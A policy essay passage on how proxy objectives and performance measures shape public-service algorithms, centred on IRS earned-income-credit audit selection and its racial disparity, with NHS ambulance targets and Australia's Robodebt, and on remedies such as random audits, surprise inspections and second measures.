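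A model that looks for overclaimed credits finds different mistakes from one that looks for underreported tax. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer isn't entitled to claim. The rules disadvantage unmarried couples, because someone who helps support a partner's child may not be allowed to claim that child. About 27% of Black claimants' returns had an error of this kind, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. The largest sums of underreported tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. A model that looks only for overclaimed credits gives them too low a priority, because the credit has a maximum value and hidden income doesn't.

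Whether a model predicted the size of an overclaim or the chance of one mattered much less, and Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drove the gap. The focus on credits does not explain all of the gap either. Even perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed would leave a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in the actual audits. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships are more likely to lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

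The agency had a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits, because those audits are cheap. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the model predicted all underreported tax, the share of audits involving claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. It would also find about $4,200 more, far more than the extra cost, although the IRS might not collect all of it.

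The choice is harder for an agency with a fixed budget because, on these averages, it finds about $178 per dollar of staff time when the model is used to find overclaimed credits and $29 when it is used to find all underreported tax. But the IRS could still narrow the disparity without moving staff to business audits. When Elzayn and colleagues kept the share of business audits fixed, ranking returns by total underreported tax produced a smaller disparity than the actual selection.

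### What the tax agency changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in 2023. The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined the response in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS had introduced a new scoring model and planned two machine-learning pilots, one of which looked at business expenses. The division that handles most EITC audits also started 53% fewer, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024.

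Reducing the number of audits burdens fewer people but doesn't make the selection fairer. If the 2014 rates were halved to 1.50% and 0.52%, the gap would shrink from 1.96 percentage points to 0.98, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited. The IRS would have to decide whether it wanted to reduce the gap or the ratio. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for the disparity. Managers wanted to select people solely by their risk of noncompliance, but that aim doesn't determine whether an overclaimed credit should count for more than hidden income. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

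The IRS judged its system for selecting audits by a misleading number, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The "no-change rate" is the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue, and a low rate is supposed to mean that the IRS is choosing the right people to audit. But if someone doesn't reply to the agency's letters, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the audit as a change. Suppose that out of 100 people audited, 40 don't reply, 40 have made a mistake and 20 were right. The no-change rate is 20%, but among the people who replied it is 33%. According to IRS officials, Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it could end up selecting people who are unlikely to answer its letters.

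There seems to be no published estimate of the racial gap under the new scoring model. In February 2026 the IRS issued an AI policy that requires an independent review of every high-impact use (IRS, 2026), which according to Money (2026) includes AI that influences whether someone is audited. The federal minimum practices for high-impact AI therefore apply, but they set no limit on differences between groups.

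The agency may also find it harder to measure the gap. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research group that estimates taxpayers' race lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. More than a quarter of the agency's 126 AI uses in June 2025 had no stated benefit, and the agency had no process to check that its AI spending served its goals. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not assessed the risks of some of them.

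The IRS opened 205,000 audits in the 2025 financial year, down from 335,000 the year before. Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, according to Hood's *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (2026). With fewer auditors, the agency has even more reason to prefer the cheap audits that helped create the gap.

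### What resists measurement

A better proxy would have helped in the health and tax cases, but for some parts of public value, any count leaves out much of what matters.

An agency can count how many refusal letters give a reason, but it is much harder to check whether that reason decided the case. A language model can write a plausible reason for any refusal, so an agency could reach 100% on this measure while its explanations became less honest.

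Dignity is also hard to count. A table of correct and incorrect flags records one false positive whether an honest applicant receives a polite request for a bank statement or an unannounced home visit. An agency can survey people about whether officials treated them with respect, but those who felt humiliated may be the least willing to answer.

Officials sometimes need discretion because the rules didn't anticipate a case, such as an applicant missing a deadline while caring for a dying parent. If one letter in 1,000 involves such a case, a random sample of 124 letters has an 88% chance of containing none. The office could collect these cases deliberately, but it would have to know what to look for.

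The chance to contest a decision depends on what the agency discloses as well as on a formal right of appeal. In November 2026 an IRS official said the agency was testing an AI agent for the later stages of potential fraud cases. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) asks what records the agency must keep so that a taxpayer can find out what the agent left out. An accuracy score would not reveal that the agent had omitted the one document that explained the taxpayer's behaviour, because every statement in the case file could still be accurate.

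### The case for explicit objectives

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that these problems are not a reason to leave decisions to experienced officials. Mullainathan is familiar with bad proxies, having also co-written the study of health costs.

An official who chooses which tax returns to check has an objective too, but nobody can inspect it. The official may not know why one return seemed suspicious, and may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. Whoever builds an algorithm has to choose what it predicts, which facts it uses and which past cases it learns from. If the law requires the agency to keep records of these choices, a court or researcher can examine them. They can also change one fact about a person, or the objective, and run the algorithm again. That makes discrimination easier to prove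 and forces the agency to acknowledge trade-offs that officials could otherwise make without telling anyone.

An explicit objective exposes a value choice only to people who are allowed to see the objective. In the tax study, Elzayn and colleagues could compare five ways of choosing among the same returns, which would have been impossible if the only record had been thousands of auditors' hunches. But the IRS keeps the details of its selection system confidential so that taxpayers can't evade it, so the researchers needed special access and could not publish everything they learned.

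Services without measures can also fail. The IRS runs a chat service for people who owe tax. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that managers had no performance measures for the chatbot and didn't check the accuracy of their usage reports. One report showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. The managers would probably have noticed the error if they had relied on that number for anything important.

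Targets can also improve a service despite the gaming. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't adopt the same targets and penalties. It finds that the English regime reduced the share of patients who waited a long time for planned treatment.

This is a convincing case for writing objectives down and measuring results, but it doesn't show that an agency should attach large rewards or penalties to a single number. Doing that caused most of the damage to the ambulance figures.

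### Which remedies work?

A second measure can show problems that the first one misses. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate its no-change rate both with and without people who didn't reply, and also judge its selection system by revenue. The IRS agreed, but in January 2025 it was still planning to include them in a review that June, so there is no evidence yet that the separate rates changed its selection.

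In 2017 NHS England replaced its 8-minute target for ambulances, partly because services had been sending several vehicles to one patient, or a car that couldn't take the patient to hospital, just to meet it. For the most urgent calls, the new standards are an average of 7 minutes and a limit of 15 minutes for nine calls in ten. Every extra minute now raises the average, so a service can no longer ignore a call once it has missed the 8-minute limit. Even so, in December 2022 patients in the next most urgent group, which includes suspected strokes, waited over 90 minutes on average, against a standard of 18. The new standards made these delays visible but didn't provide more ambulances or free up hospital beds.

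Minimum scores stop an agency from trading away accuracy for speed, as long as it can measure both. But people can game a minimum, as the spike just under 8 minutes shows. An agency should publish the full distribution of results so that outsiders can see whether implausibly many fall just on the right side of the limit. The staff who must meet the minimum should not be the ones who record the results.

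Among the remedies, samples drawn by outsiders have the best evidence behind them. The tax researchers could test other objectives only because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 randomly selected taxpayers over several years. Such audits burden people who have done nothing wrong, but they made up only about 2% of audits for 2014.

Surprise tests also work for advice, because staff can't prepare for them. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* describes how inspectors asked staff one of three tax questions. On 20 visits, staff gave a wrong answer about recovering a share of a joint refund that had gone towards a spouse's old tax debt. On four visits, they gave a wrong answer about selling a home. If the inspectors asked each question on about 30 visits, staff were wrong about the refund roughly two-thirds of the time and about the home sale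 13% of the time. An overall score would have hidden that difference.

A successful appeal can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but appeals are a poor guide to how common a fault is, because not everyone affected appeals. People who don't answer letters from the IRS, for example, are unlikely to appeal its decisions. Suppose an office makes 500 wrong decisions in each of two groups. If 20% of the people affected in one group appeal and 5% in the other, and all of them win, the office will see 100 mistakes in the first group and 25 in the second.

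The agency also has to act on what it learns. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated many benefit debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, even if they had worked for only part of it. From 2017 a tribunal ruled in individual cases that this didn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge those rulings in court, but it kept using the method until November 2019, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023. An agency could avoid this by requiring a senior official to respond in writing whenever several appeals succeed for the same reason.

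GAO found that the IRS's selection system contained risk scores that varied by sex and that the agency had not updated since 2001. A fixed review date might have prompted someone to ask whether the scores still made sense. But officials can postpone a review indefinitely if missing it has no consequences. A stronger rule would require officials to switch the system off unless its approval is renewed, with one short extension so that late paperwork doesn't stop a useful service.

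The cheapest remedy is for the agency to publish a statement of what it doesn't measure. There seems to be no good evidence on whether this changes what agencies do, but it would at least make it harder to present a test result as proof that a whole service is good. A benefits office, for example, could tell applicants that it checks its letters for errors about entitlement, amounts, deadlines and appeal rights, but not whether people understand the letters, find them respectful or get suitable help in unusual circumstances. The statement should also give the phone number of someone who can deal with those problems, because otherwise it would mostly protect the office.
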